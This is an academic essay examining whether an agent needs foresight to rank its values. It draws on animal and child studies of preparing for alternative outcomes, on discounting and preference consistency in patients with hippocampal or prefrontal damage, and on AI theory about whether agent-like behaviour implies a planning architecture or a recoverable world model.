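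An agent that works out value by imagining outcomes does not need to compare alternative futures. A rat can value the right arm of a maze for its water without considering the left arm. A means-end hierarchy therefore requires a causal model but no ranking of ultimate ends. A fixed priority for water over food can exist without a causal model. The rat needs both a causal model and a ranking when it has to choose between arms it has not tried since something changed, because it must know what each arm leads to and which outcome it prefers.

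## Evidence on who can consider alternative futures

A rat that predicts where each arm of a maze leads may still picture only one arm at a time. The conclusion of the five-step argument requires the rat to represent both outcomes together, as events that might each happen. Psychologists have looked for this ability in children, apes and elephants by showing them an event that could turn out in two ways and watching how they prepare. If a creature without this ability still ranks one thing above another, the argument fails.

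### The forked tube

In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a test that needs almost no instructions. An experimenter holds a reward above an upright tube that forks into two exits at the bottom, then drops it in. The participant can't tell which exit the reward will come out of, so they must hold a hand under each exit to catch it every time rather than half the time.

Four-year-olds covered both exits on the first trial and kept doing so. Two-year-olds mostly covered one. The researchers also tested three chimpanzees and five orangutans, which did about as well as the two-year-olds. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the chimpanzees and one orangutan covered both exits at least once, and that one chimpanzee did so on 34 of 84 trials. But Seed and Dickerson point out in *Future thinking*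 that the apes always went back to using one hand. Anyone who understood why two hands work would have no obvious reason to stop using both.

Success on the first trial is fairly good evidence of foresight, but failure is harder to interpret. Seed and Dickerson note that young children and chimpanzees expect food to fall straight down even when it enters a slanted or S-shaped tube, so they may not understand tubes well enough to see that there are two possible results. They also describe an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds could lay out mats to catch a toy mouse coming down a forked slide. Only a minority laid two mats, but the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way, so they could represent the alternative even though most had not prepared for it.

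Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) argue that to prepare for two possible outcomes, a child must represent the possible actions as well as the possible events. They tested this by asking children to catch a ball that could fall from either exit of a forked tube. Hope and colleagues report that when three-year-olds were first shown both strategies, covering one exit or covering both, they covered both about as often as four-year-olds do. The main obstacle for three-year-olds may therefore be thinking to use a second hand.

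Lambert and Osvath (2018, *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*) checked whether the task itself was too hard for chimpanzees. On some trials, the researchers dropped two rewards at once into two parallel tubes, so nothing was uncertain. The chimpanzees covered both exits on only 24.4% of these trials, which suggests that using two hands is awkward for them or doesn't readily occur to them. But when a single reward could fall from either tube, they covered both exits on just 3.4% of trials, so awkwardness can't be the whole explanation. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* reports a similar pattern in children aged two and a half, who covered two exits more readily for two certain targets than for one uncertain one.

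### One imagined outcome or several possible ones

The psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have proposed that a child covers only one exit because the child imagines the reward coming out there and takes this to be what will happen. They call this a minimal representation of possibility. The child represents a possible outcome but does not mark it as merely possible. Adults can mark an outcome this way, using the kind of concept that the word "might" expresses, and so can keep the other outcome in mind as well.

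Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, used three treasure chests to test whether three-year-olds recognize that a coin could be in either of two places. An experimenter hid one coin in a chest that stood alone and another in one of a pair of chests. The child could then open one chest and keep what was inside. The lone chest was the best choice because it was certain to contain a coin. But a child who imagines the second coin in one chest of the pair, and treats that as fact, will think she knows where both coins are and will choose between those two chests at random. Twenty-four three-year-olds chose the lone chest about 62% of the time. In earlier research, chimpanzees chose it 51% of the time.

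Children who picked a side at random would also choose the lone chest about half the time, so the researchers asked a second group to throw away one chest and keep the contents of the other two. These children threw away a chest from the pair 89% of the time, well above the 67% expected by chance. This ruled out random choice of a side, but children who understood that either chest in the pair might be empty would do the same. A third group therefore threw away one chest and then chose between the remaining two. After discarding one of the pair, they chose the lone chest only 51% of the time. They apparently believed that the other chest in the pair definitely held a coin, when the chance was one in two.

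Leahy and colleagues suggest that about four-fifths of three-year-olds treat one imagined outcome as a fact and the rest recognise that it is only possible. The first group would choose the lone chest half the time and the second group would always choose it, so three-year-olds overall would choose it 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6), close to the observed 62%. Leahy and colleagues leave open whether most three-year-olds lack the concept of possibility or have it and fail to use it in these games.

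The children were mistaken about where the coins were, but they evidently preferred a coin to an empty chest, and two coins to one. Similarly, the rat at the fork could rank food (worth 8 to it) above water (worth 4) while imagining only one outcome for each arm.

A rat that takes one imagined outcome for a fact chooses badly when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose the left arm has food on only 30% of days and is otherwise empty. A rat that allows for both possibilities values the left arm at 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4 and goes right for the water. A rat that imagines the food and treats it as certain values the left arm at 8 and goes left. Both rats rank food above water, but the first is better at applying this ranking to a gamble because it represents the alternatives together.

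It also affects what an observer can learn by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. An agent that mistakes every gamble for a sure thing would ignore the probabilities, so its choices would show the order of its preferences but not their relative strength.

### Two ropes and two platforms

Chimpanzees do better in some tasks that don't involve catching. For *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities* (2021), Engelmann, Völter and colleagues put a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on its own platform. A single rope ran through a loop on each platform, with both ends in the chimpanzee's room. Pulling both ends together brought in both platforms, but pulling only one end brought in one platform and put the other permanently out of reach.

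In the first experiment, six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were opaque than when they could see the apple inside. In the second, the containers were always opaque, and nine chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they hadn't watched the experimenter hide the apple than when they had, although this difference was only just statistically significant. They were also less likely to open the second container if they had found apple in the first, which suggests they weren't expecting two pieces.

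Engelmann and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees could behave this way only if they represented both possibilities at once. That seems too strong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, suggest that a chimpanzee might pull in both containers just to see what is in them. Similarly, a person who has lost her keys may bring both her coats to the table before thinking about either pocket. The apple was also already in one of the containers, so the chimpanzees were uncertain about the present, not the future.

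Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, made the future event itself uncertain. Fifteen chimpanzees sat in front of two tilting platforms, each holding a piece of food. A human competitor dropped a stone down a tube above the platforms. If the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the food rolled away towards the competitor. The chimpanzees protected both platforms on 73% of trials when the tube was forked and could send the stone either way, compared with 49% when a straight tube threatened only one platform.

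Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, object that the chimpanzees protected both platforms about half the time with the straight tube, when they had no reason to. By their count, eight animals protected both on the first trial with the forked tube, and seven did so on the first trial with the straight one. A chimpanzee might also hold both platforms because it wants both pieces of food, without considering that the stone will hit only one platform. The forked tube had an exit above each piece of food, which could have drawn attention to both.

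Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept in their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, that the number of exits could have affected attention. They answer that their rope experiments did not have this problem, and that the chimpanzees in them tended to stop searching once they had found the food. But they acknowledge that chimpanzees have failed a cup task with the same logic as the three treasure chests. They propose that researchers on both sides design experiments together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean.

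### Guesses that could be wrong

Jones and Call found a simpler way to test whether a chimpanzee treats a guess as a fact. They put a whole grape under one of two cups and let the chimpanzee choose a cup. Before giving it the contents, they replaced the other cup with half a grape in plain view and let it choose again. A chimpanzee that has imagined the grape under its chosen cup and believes it is there should keep that cup, whether or not it saw the experimenter hide the grape.

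In the second experiment, the experimenter always hid the grape out of sight, but sometimes it could be under only one cup. In the fourth, after the first choice, the experimenter lifted the other cup and either removed the whole grape from under it or showed that it was empty.

| Experiment | Situation | Average share taking the half grape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saw the grape go under a cup | 11% |
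| 1 | Did not see which of two cups | 53% |
| 2 | Did not see, but only one cup | About 10% |
| 2 | Did not see which of two cups | 37% |
| 4 | Other cup proved empty | 13% |
| 4 | Other cup held the grape | 71% |

All nine chimpanzees in the first experiment took the half grape more often when they had not seen where the whole one went. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they believed their first guess. It also fits a sensible response to risk. An unseen grape under one of two cups is worth half a grape on average, the same as the certain option, and the group chose each option about equally often. However, individuals varied widely, choosing the half grape between 8% and 92% of the time.

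The fourth experiment tested the disjunctive syllogism, in which an animal reasons that if the grape is under cup A or cup B, and it is not under A, it must be under B. Six of the nine chimpanzees individually adjusted their choices to what the other cup had held. An earlier version of the experiment had produced no clear difference across the group, although one chimpanzee, Velu, was right on all 24 trials. Jones and Call admit that the animals might have been revising a probability instead of deducing where the grape must be. Either process would require them to treat what was under one cup as evidence about what was under the other.

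Other primates may have a similar ability. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* reports that four baboons, as a group, chose better than chance after finding one cup of a pair empty.

The chimpanzees seem to have ranked the rewards the same way throughout these experiments. They kept the whole grape nearly 90% of the time when they had seen it, so they preferred it to half a grape. They often took the half when they hadn't seen the whole grape, but a change in their estimate of what was under the cup is enough to explain that.

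### Two hands, and one trunk

In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (2026), Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues returned to the task of catching food from a tube. They fixed an upside-down U-shaped tube to the bars of the chimpanzees' sleeping room. Its ends were 60 centimetres apart and closer to the ground than in earlier versions, so an animal could comfortably reach both. The chimpanzees had practised catching food from a straight tube, but nobody had trained them to use two hands.

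In their first session, 11 of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends on at least one of 18 trials. Four did so on at least half of the trials, and one on all 18. The average was 21% of trials, and seven chimpanzees never used two hands in any session. Only one piece of food fell each time, so the chimpanzees could not have been trying to protect two pieces, the explanation Redshaw and Suddendorf had suggested for the platforms.

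Warren and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee may instead reach for both ends simply because food comes out of them. A comparison with a tube that always delivered food on the same side would help, since an animal that understood the difference should then use one hand. Without that comparison, the study shows that many chimpanzees can readily produce the behaviour that psychologists treat as evidence of understanding in four-year-olds, but it is less clear that they do so for the same reason.

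The researchers also tested the chimpanzees in pairs, expecting that two animals might each cover one end of the tube. A pair could prepare for both outcomes this way even if each member imagined only one. Wild chimpanzees hunting a monkey may block its escape routes similarly. But the pairs shared the tube on only 12 of 684 trials. Individual chimpanzees used two hands more often after the paired sessions than before, perhaps because competition had made them try harder.

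Elephants did less well. Hope and colleagues gave 12 Asian elephants a forked tube. An elephant could cover both exits by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest under the other. Eight elephants did this at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did it with any regularity. She first covered both exits after 205 trials, which suggests trial and error more than insight. In the trials she did alone after that, she covered both exits 46% of the time and got the food 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% she could expect from covering one.

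Hope and colleagues also doubt that the other elephants had much reason to try. An elephant can eat up to 250 kilograms of food a day, and covering both exits would have earned it only about six extra pieces of apple in a set of 12 trials. An elephant that understood both possibilities might still decide that six pieces of apple weren't worth curling its trunk uncomfortably. Its failure would then reflect a preference for comfort over apple, which the experimenters would have mistaken for a lack of foresight.

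Keeping track of pretend objects may draw on some of the same abilities as considering possible futures, although a pretend object is not itself a possible future. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye, 2026) describes an experimenter who pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then pretended to empty one. When she asked Kanzi where the juice was, he usually pointed to the other cup. Given a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually picked the real juice, so he seems to have distinguished what he imagined from what was there. Kanzi had spent decades learning to communicate with symbols, so he may not be typical of bonobos.

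### Chance outcomes and choices of one's own

None of the tube experiments involves a conflict of values. A chimpanzee wants the grape whichever side it falls on, and it doesn't choose the side. A hungry and thirsty rat at a fork, by contrast, chooses between a path to food and a path to water. An animal could be good at preparing for chance outcomes and bad at weighing food against water, or the other way round.

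Engelmann and colleagues make a similar distinction in their reply to Redshaw and Suddendorf. They suggest that the most basic way of thinking about possibilities may be to consider what one can do oneself, and that considering what might happen regardless of one's actions may be harder. Three-year-olds do well at a game in which they choose between a container that is certain to give them the object they want and one that only might. On this view, they do better at this game than with the forked tube because the result depends on their choice and they don't have to invent a new action.

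Someone choosing between actions may also not need to represent that the actions exclude each other. Redshaw and Suddendorf think that animals might represent two possibilities without representing that only one can come true, and they cite the alternating activity in the rat hippocampus as evidence. Such an animal would not understand that covering both exits guarantees catching a falling grape. This limitation may do no harm to a rat at a fork, because the rat can't run both ways at once anyway.

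A rat that regularly acts on its thirst over a competing drive has a ranking that settles the conflict, whether or not it notices the conflict. The foresight argument needs the claim that an agent must recognise a conflict to have such a ranking. A defender could reasonably reply that an agent whose body merely prevents it from taking both options has not recognised a conflict between them, but this does not show that having a ranking requires recognising the conflict.

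These experiments therefore test an ability that the foresight argument treats as necessary, but not whether rankings depend on it. To test that, researchers would have to measure both the ability and the rankings in the same individuals. For instance, they could check whether the chimpanzees that never used two hands also chose less consistently between foods. If ranking required the ability to represent alternatives together, those chimpanzees should show no stable preferences.

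### People who cannot imagine their own future

People with brain damage provide a more direct test, because some can no longer picture the future but can still say what they prefer. They have usually lost episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, such as a first day at school. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes the prominent idea that people construct imagined futures from episodic memories. People with severe damage to the hippocampus, which is central to episodic memory, often have trouble imagining what they will do tomorrow as well as remembering what they did yesterday.

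The best-known case is K.C., a Canadian man who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident at age 30. He kept much of his general knowledge but could not recall any event from his life. He also could not imagine one in his future, and described his mind as blank when he tried.

Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, offered K.C. hypothetical choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. Most people discount delayed rewards, and a common formula for this is:

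present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures how steeply a person discounts. If k is 0.05 per month, $100 in a year is worth 100 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 12) = $62.50 today. Someone with this rate should take $70 now but turn down $50 now and wait for the $100. Researchers can vary the sums and delays to tell whether a person's choices follow an orderly curve.

When K.C., who had hippocampal amnesia, chose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later, his rate of discounting and his consistency were both within the range of people without brain damage. Yet he could not imagine any personal use for the money, and when he chose to wait for a larger sum he could not give a reason. Kwan, Craver, Rosenbaum and colleagues found in 2013 that other people with hippocampal amnesia also discounted future rewards normally.

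K.C. therefore had a ranking of present and future rewards, and could use it, without picturing himself receiving any of them. His case is stronger evidence against the need for vivid imagination than people's confident preferences about becoming parents, because prospective parents can at least try to picture parenthood.

The evidence that ranking values doesn't require a more modest kind of foresight is weaker. K.C. understood what a year was and what money could buy, and the experimenters described both options to him. He may therefore have represented two alternative futures as facts, much as someone can compare two pension plans without imagining old age. He had also been an adult with a working hippocampus for years before the accident, and might have formed his attitudes to money and waiting by thinking ahead. People whose hippocampal damage dates from early childhood would be a better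 test of whether acquiring a ranking requires foresight. But even if K.C. had needed foresight to form his ranking, he kept the ranking after he lost the ability to imagine the future.

### When preferences become less consistent

Hippocampal damage seems to affect some everyday choices. Akram Bakkour and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, asked people to choose between snacks. In healthy volunteers, hippocampal activity increased with the time they took to decide. People with hippocampal damage took longer than others, and their choices followed their own ratings of the snacks less closely. The damage had less effect when they judged the colour of a display of moving dots, which suggests that the problem was not just general slowness.

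A larger study had already found a similar effect. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (2017), Ayse Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues compared 31 people who had epilepsy and hippocampal damage with 30 people who had epilepsy elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy volunteers. The people with hippocampal damage were less consistent when choosing between candy bars, but no less consistent when picking the larger of two numbers. Those with more extensive hippocampal damage made less consistent choices between candy bars.

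These results give some support to the view that ranking values requires foresight. People's choices between snacks become noisier without the hippocampus, perhaps because it helps them imagine eating each one. But the hippocampus also supports memory, and people may need it to recall what a particular candy bar tastes like. Rats with damage to the insular cortex had a comparable problem judging the worth of absent food. People with noisier choices also still have a ranking, but they apply it less reliably.

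The results for snacks and for K.C.'s choices about money may differ because choosing a snack requires a person to work out more. A choice between $70 today and $100 in a year contains the relevant numbers. The appeal of a snack depends on its taste, how filling it is and what the person ate earlier, and she may have to combine these each time she chooses. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the studies tested different people and measured consistency in different ways.

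Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, makes people's preferences less consistent even when they have nothing uncertain to predict. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in decision making*, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2007) asked 21 people with frontal lobe damage and 19 without which they preferred in a series of pairs, including pairs of foods, colours and famous people. They counted how often each person's preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. People with ventromedial damage were significantly less consistent than the others, while those with frontal damage elsewhere performed normally.

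Preferring green to orange requires no foresight, which suggests that the region helps people keep or compare values, and that an orderly ranking depends more on this than on foresight. This conclusion is tentative because ventromedial damage also affects thinking about the future. In an earlier study, *Dissociable elements of human foresight* (2005), Fellows and Farah found that people with this damage thought less far ahead about their own lives, although they discounted delayed money normally. Later studies found that such damage can impair people's ability to imagine future events in detail. Inconsistent preferences and impaired foresight could occur together without one causing the other, and K.C.'s orderly choices suggest that losing the ability to imagine the future does not by itself make preferences inconsistent.

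### Changing a ranking by imagining the future

Imagination may matter more for revising a preference. People usually become more willing to wait for a larger reward if an experimenter reminds them of something they expect to be doing when it arrives, such as taking a holiday. The reminder seems to work by giving the future more weight, since it changes neither the size of the rewards nor the delay.

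Two studies from 2015 tested whether reminders of a future event reduce discounting in people who can't picture the event. Kwan, Craver, Rosenbaum and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, found that reminders could do so even in people with amnesia and a poor ability to imagine future experiences. Daniela Palombo, Margaret Keane and Mieke Verfaellie found that people with amnesia did not benefit from prompts that encouraged healthy volunteers to think about future events. The groups were small, and the studies used different prompts and participants. They leave open whether knowing that one will be on holiday in three months can be enough to change how one values money at that time, or whether one must also imagine the holiday.

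In both studies, people had preferences about waiting before anyone prompted them. Someone with amnesia may lose a way of questioning those preferences. A person who waits for $100 because she pictures a trip she wants to take can reconsider if the trip is cancelled. K.C. could not say why he preferred to wait, so he had no reason of that kind to reconsider.

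## What goal-directed behaviour shows about an agent's model of the world

K.C. could tell researchers that his mind went blank when he tried to imagine his future, but an observer has to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it represents alternative futures. Success at reaching goals seems to be good evidence that it does. If a rat finds water however the experimenter arranges the walls of a maze, it seems to know where the arms lead and pick the best one. Computer scientists have tried to establish when this kind of inference is sound, and some of their results are mathematical proofs.

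### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two ways a system can hit a target. A selection process evaluates several options and outputs one of them. A program that designs bridges, for example, might generate thousands of designs, score each one for strength and print the best. The bad designs do no harm because only the printed one is used. A control process follows a single course and adjusts it along the way. It can't go back and try another, and every action affects what it can do next.

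A thermostat is a control process. When its sensor registers that a room is too cold, it turns on the heating, without evaluating what would happen if it didn't. A heat-seeking missile is also a control process. It may contain a simple world model that tracks its target, but it probably steers by a formula rather than by considering several flight paths. A chess program plays a single game and cannot take back its moves, so from the outside it is a control process too. Internally, though, it runs a selection process, because it examines many possible moves and scores each one before it plays.

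A missile that tracks its target with a world model predicts without comparing. A rat that relies on stored values does the reverse, since it picks the higher of two numbers without predicting any events:

| System | Uses a model of what will happen | Compares options before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Guided missile | Sometimes | No |
| Rat using stored values | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |

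Only the chess program does everything the foresight argument describes. But a system can have a priority ranking without predicting outcomes or comparing them. Many thermostats have a frost setting, which turns on the heating near freezing point even if the owner has switched it off to save fuel. This ranks protecting the pipes above saving fuel, although the thermostat neither predicts a burst pipe nor compares it with a heating bill.

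Demski has no formal definition of the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. One researcher commenting on the post thought that systems that search internally would be more likely to keep pursuing their goals in unfamiliar conditions, while pure controllers would tend to stop working. If that is right, an observer could look for signs of search by changing an agent's surroundings. But the researcher had little confidence in the argument, because a controller might also cope with a very wide range of conditions.

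### Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent-Structure Problem*, a LessWrong page that collects posts on the question, people usually mean an architecture that involves some kind of search. If the behaviour does imply such an architecture, an observer who sees a system reliably reach its goals can conclude that it searches among possible actions.

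The usual objection is that a lookup table, a list that gives an action for every situation the system might meet, could produce the same behaviour. A rat's table might have one line that tells it to turn right when it is thirsty at the fork, another for when it is hungry there, and further lines for every other maze. If the list were long enough, the rat would behave exactly like one that planned, but it would only be finding the matching line and following it.

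One answer is that the lookup table has to come from somewhere. A chess player who has memorised a book of openings can play ten strong moves without comparing any alternatives, but other players had to compare moves to write the book. On this view, agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture either in the system or somewhere in its history. This makes the claim more plausible but less useful to someone who wants to know what is happening inside a rat. For example, a crayfish's tail-flip was shaped by natural selection among many nervous systems, but this doesn't show that the crayfish compares anything.

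In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tries to turn Garrabrant's question into one that a proof could answer. Altair takes agent structure to consist of a world model, a planning module that finds possible actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose between those results. Altair imagines running every possible program in many environments and keeping only those that do well. The environments have to vary because a simple trick can work if they are all alike. For example, someone can get out of any maze without loops by keeping one hand on the left wall, which requires no planning.

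Altair then excludes lookup tables by removing programs that take too long to describe. If a program receives one of two signals at each step, a complete table needs 1,024 rows to cover every sequence of ten signals and over a million to cover every sequence of twenty, while a program that calculates its response can stay the same length. Altair hopes to show that the short programs that remain must have more and more agent structure as they run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined how to measure agent structure, and would find a disproof just as interesting.

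Two later posts prove smaller results. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the minimum size of a lookup table. Suppose a system has responded correctly to 100 different inputs, each with a different output. A table would have to store 200 entries, which would need 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,530 bits, even with the best possible compression. If the system's program is shorter than that, it can't be a lookup table. An observer must know the program's length to draw this conclusion, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. A commenter objected that most real programs mix calculation with stored answers.

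*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* considers an agent in a world that keeps growing. A finite lookup table eventually runs out of entries, and the agent must then fall back on a default action, such as always turning left. An agent whose success grows faster than any default would allow can't be using such a table. If it has finitely many internal states, it must take each of at least two actions in response to infinitely many inputs, so it must treat many different inputs alike. The post describes this as far short of agent structure. A rat that always turned towards the smell of water could meet the condition without planning.

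### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result about one of Altair's three parts. They show that an observer can recover a world model from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

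The setting is a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent has at least two actions to choose from, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in, and can eventually get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If pressing a lever produces a pellet 70% of the time, P is 0.7 for that result. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be.

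The simplest goals the observer can give the agent are to reach a certain state or perform a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. The observer can put simple goals in a fixed order and join these sequences with "or", so that achieving any one of them is enough. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, n, is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

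The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. It must meet this standard for every goal of depth n or less.

Each goal in the proof has two halves, and the agent can't achieve both. Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the lever produces a pellet. She tells the rat either to turn left and then get at most k pellets from ten presses, or to turn right and then get more than k. The turn doesn't affect the lever, and only shows which half of the goal the rat is trying to achieve.

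If P is 0.7 and k is 6, the chance of at most six pellets is about 35% and the chance of more than six is about 65%, so the rat should turn right. If k is 7, the chances are about 62% and 38%, so it should turn left. The observer raises k from 0 to 10 and notes when the rat first turns left. A perfect rat does so at 7, so she estimates that P is about 0.7. An imperfect rat may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With a failure rate of 0.5, it would first turn left when k was 6, 7 or 8.

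This method resembles the outcome-devaluation test, since in both cases the experimenter changes what the agent is aiming for and infers what it knows from how its actions change. By repeating it for every state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole world model. More presses give a more precise estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. Each press adds two simple goals, one for going to the lever and pressing it and one for the result, so N presses require a depth of 2N + 1. The theorem guarantees that:

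|estimate of P − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1 at a depth of 51. At a depth of 5,001 it is at most 0.01, because making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many presses.

| Goal depth (n) | Presses | Limit on error if δ = 0 | Limit on error if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
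| 5 | 2 | 0.35 | None |
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | None |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The last column is for an agent that may succeed only 1% as often as the best possible one. If it does even that well at goals with thousands of steps, its choices reveal a fairly accurate world model. But if an agent can manage only goals of depth 5, an estimate of 0.5 could be off by 0.35 even if the agent is perfect at those goals. The theorem is therefore of little use for studying animals that can plan only a few steps ahead. Experimenters also could not communicate goals like these to a rat.

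Even a capable agent may know nothing about rare events. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of springing a trap. At a depth of 51, the limit on the error is about 0.006, six times that probability, so the agent may act as though the trap didn't exist.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned about this world from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. However, every agent already had an explicit world model and used it to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover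 such a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether agents built without one acquire one.

Leonard Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but those are probabilities that an observer can assign to an agent as its beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own theorem recovers the true probabilities of the agent's world, so the agent's choices must contain real information about that world. They also criticise Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A rule that prescribes the same action in every state could count as a model under that theorem.

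### Agents with only immediate goals

At a goal depth of 1, the theorem puts no useful limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no other method could do better if the agent must achieve each goal with its next action. Suppose a rat has one move in which to find food. It should turn left if there is food on the left 90% of the time and on the right 60% of the time, but also if the chances are 20% and 10%. Its choice shows that left is at least as good as right, but puts no limit on either probability.

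The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice the agent makes there is optimal, so its choices are consistent with any value of P from 0 to 1. An observer who sees only those choices can't rule out that the world is like this.

An agent with only immediate goals can still have a priority ranking. For example, an animal could put water before food and always make the best next move towards whichever it is seeking. Its ranking would be definite, but an observer couldn't infer even one probability from its choices. A long journey doesn't by itself require a world model either, since a rat can learn a long route to one reward from stored values alone. An agent needs a world model when it has to achieve many different goals that each take many steps.

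### Randomising agents and hidden states

The first theorem assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances and can see the true state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If a rat with the same goal sometimes turns left and sometimes right, the observer looks for the value of k at which a left turn becomes more likely than a right turn.

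For this to work, the failure rate must be below 0.5. A rat that tossed a coin to choose between the two halves of every goal would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its turns would reveal nothing. With a lower failure rate, the limit on the error after N presses is:

√[2P(1 − P)L ÷ N] + 2L ÷ 3N + 1 ÷ N

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ). If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, this comes to about 0.18 after 25 presses, compared with 0.1 for an agent that doesn't randomise. After 2,500 presses it is about 0.012 instead of 0.01. An agent can therefore hide some of what it knows by randomising, but not much if it does well at long sequences of goals.

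Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler. The original proof treats each of the 848 ways to get at most six pellets from ten presses as a separate sequence. But the agent only needs to be offered two sequences at a time, such as several pellets in a row or several misses in a row. If P is 0.7, a perfect rat would rather aim for three pellets in a row (a 34% chance) than a single miss (30%), but would rather aim for a single miss than four pellets in a row (24%). Those two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

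The result about hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually press the lever as many times as it needs. The agent makes its only important decision at the start, when it chooses which half of the goal to aim for, and the right choice depends on P. It may then achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

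The result might fail if the agent had to hurry. It would also fail if the observer stated the goals in terms of what the agent can see, because if everything looked the same to the agent, it wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. Most of an animal's goals seem closer to goals about what it can see.

### Containing a model without using it

Cifuentes's wandering agent has accurate information about its world but doesn't know where it is, and could hardly use that information to picture what will happen next. Richens and colleagues claim that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They remark that the maintenance robot's task intuitively involves weighing two courses of action, but their theorem requires only that the robot succeed often enough.

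A lookup table could meet that requirement. If it gave the right first turn for every goal about the lever, an observer could work out from it how often the lever produces a pellet. Each line records only one turn, so the observer would have to combine many lines to find that probability. A rat that followed the table would contain the information needed to compare futures, but it would not compare them.

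In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on internal representations, because the world is its own best model. The theorem counts against this view for agents with many long-term goals, since their choices must carry detailed information about the world. But Brooks could accept that their choices carry this information and still deny that any part of such an agent works as a model.

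A defender of the foresight argument can use the theorem to support step 4, that comparing untaken courses requires representing their results. The support depends on what "representing" means. If it means only that an agent's choices carry accurate information about the effects of its actions, the theorem shows that a capable enough agent must represent those effects. But a lookup table also represents them in this sense, without imagining or comparing anything.

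The theorem also doesn't concern the ranking of values. The observer supplies the goals, and both halves of a goal are worth the same to the agent, so it only has to judge which half it is more likely to achieve. A rat that puts water before food in one familiar maze is not a general agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does imply that a creature needs information about the effects of its actions to pursue many different goals over many steps, however it ranks them.

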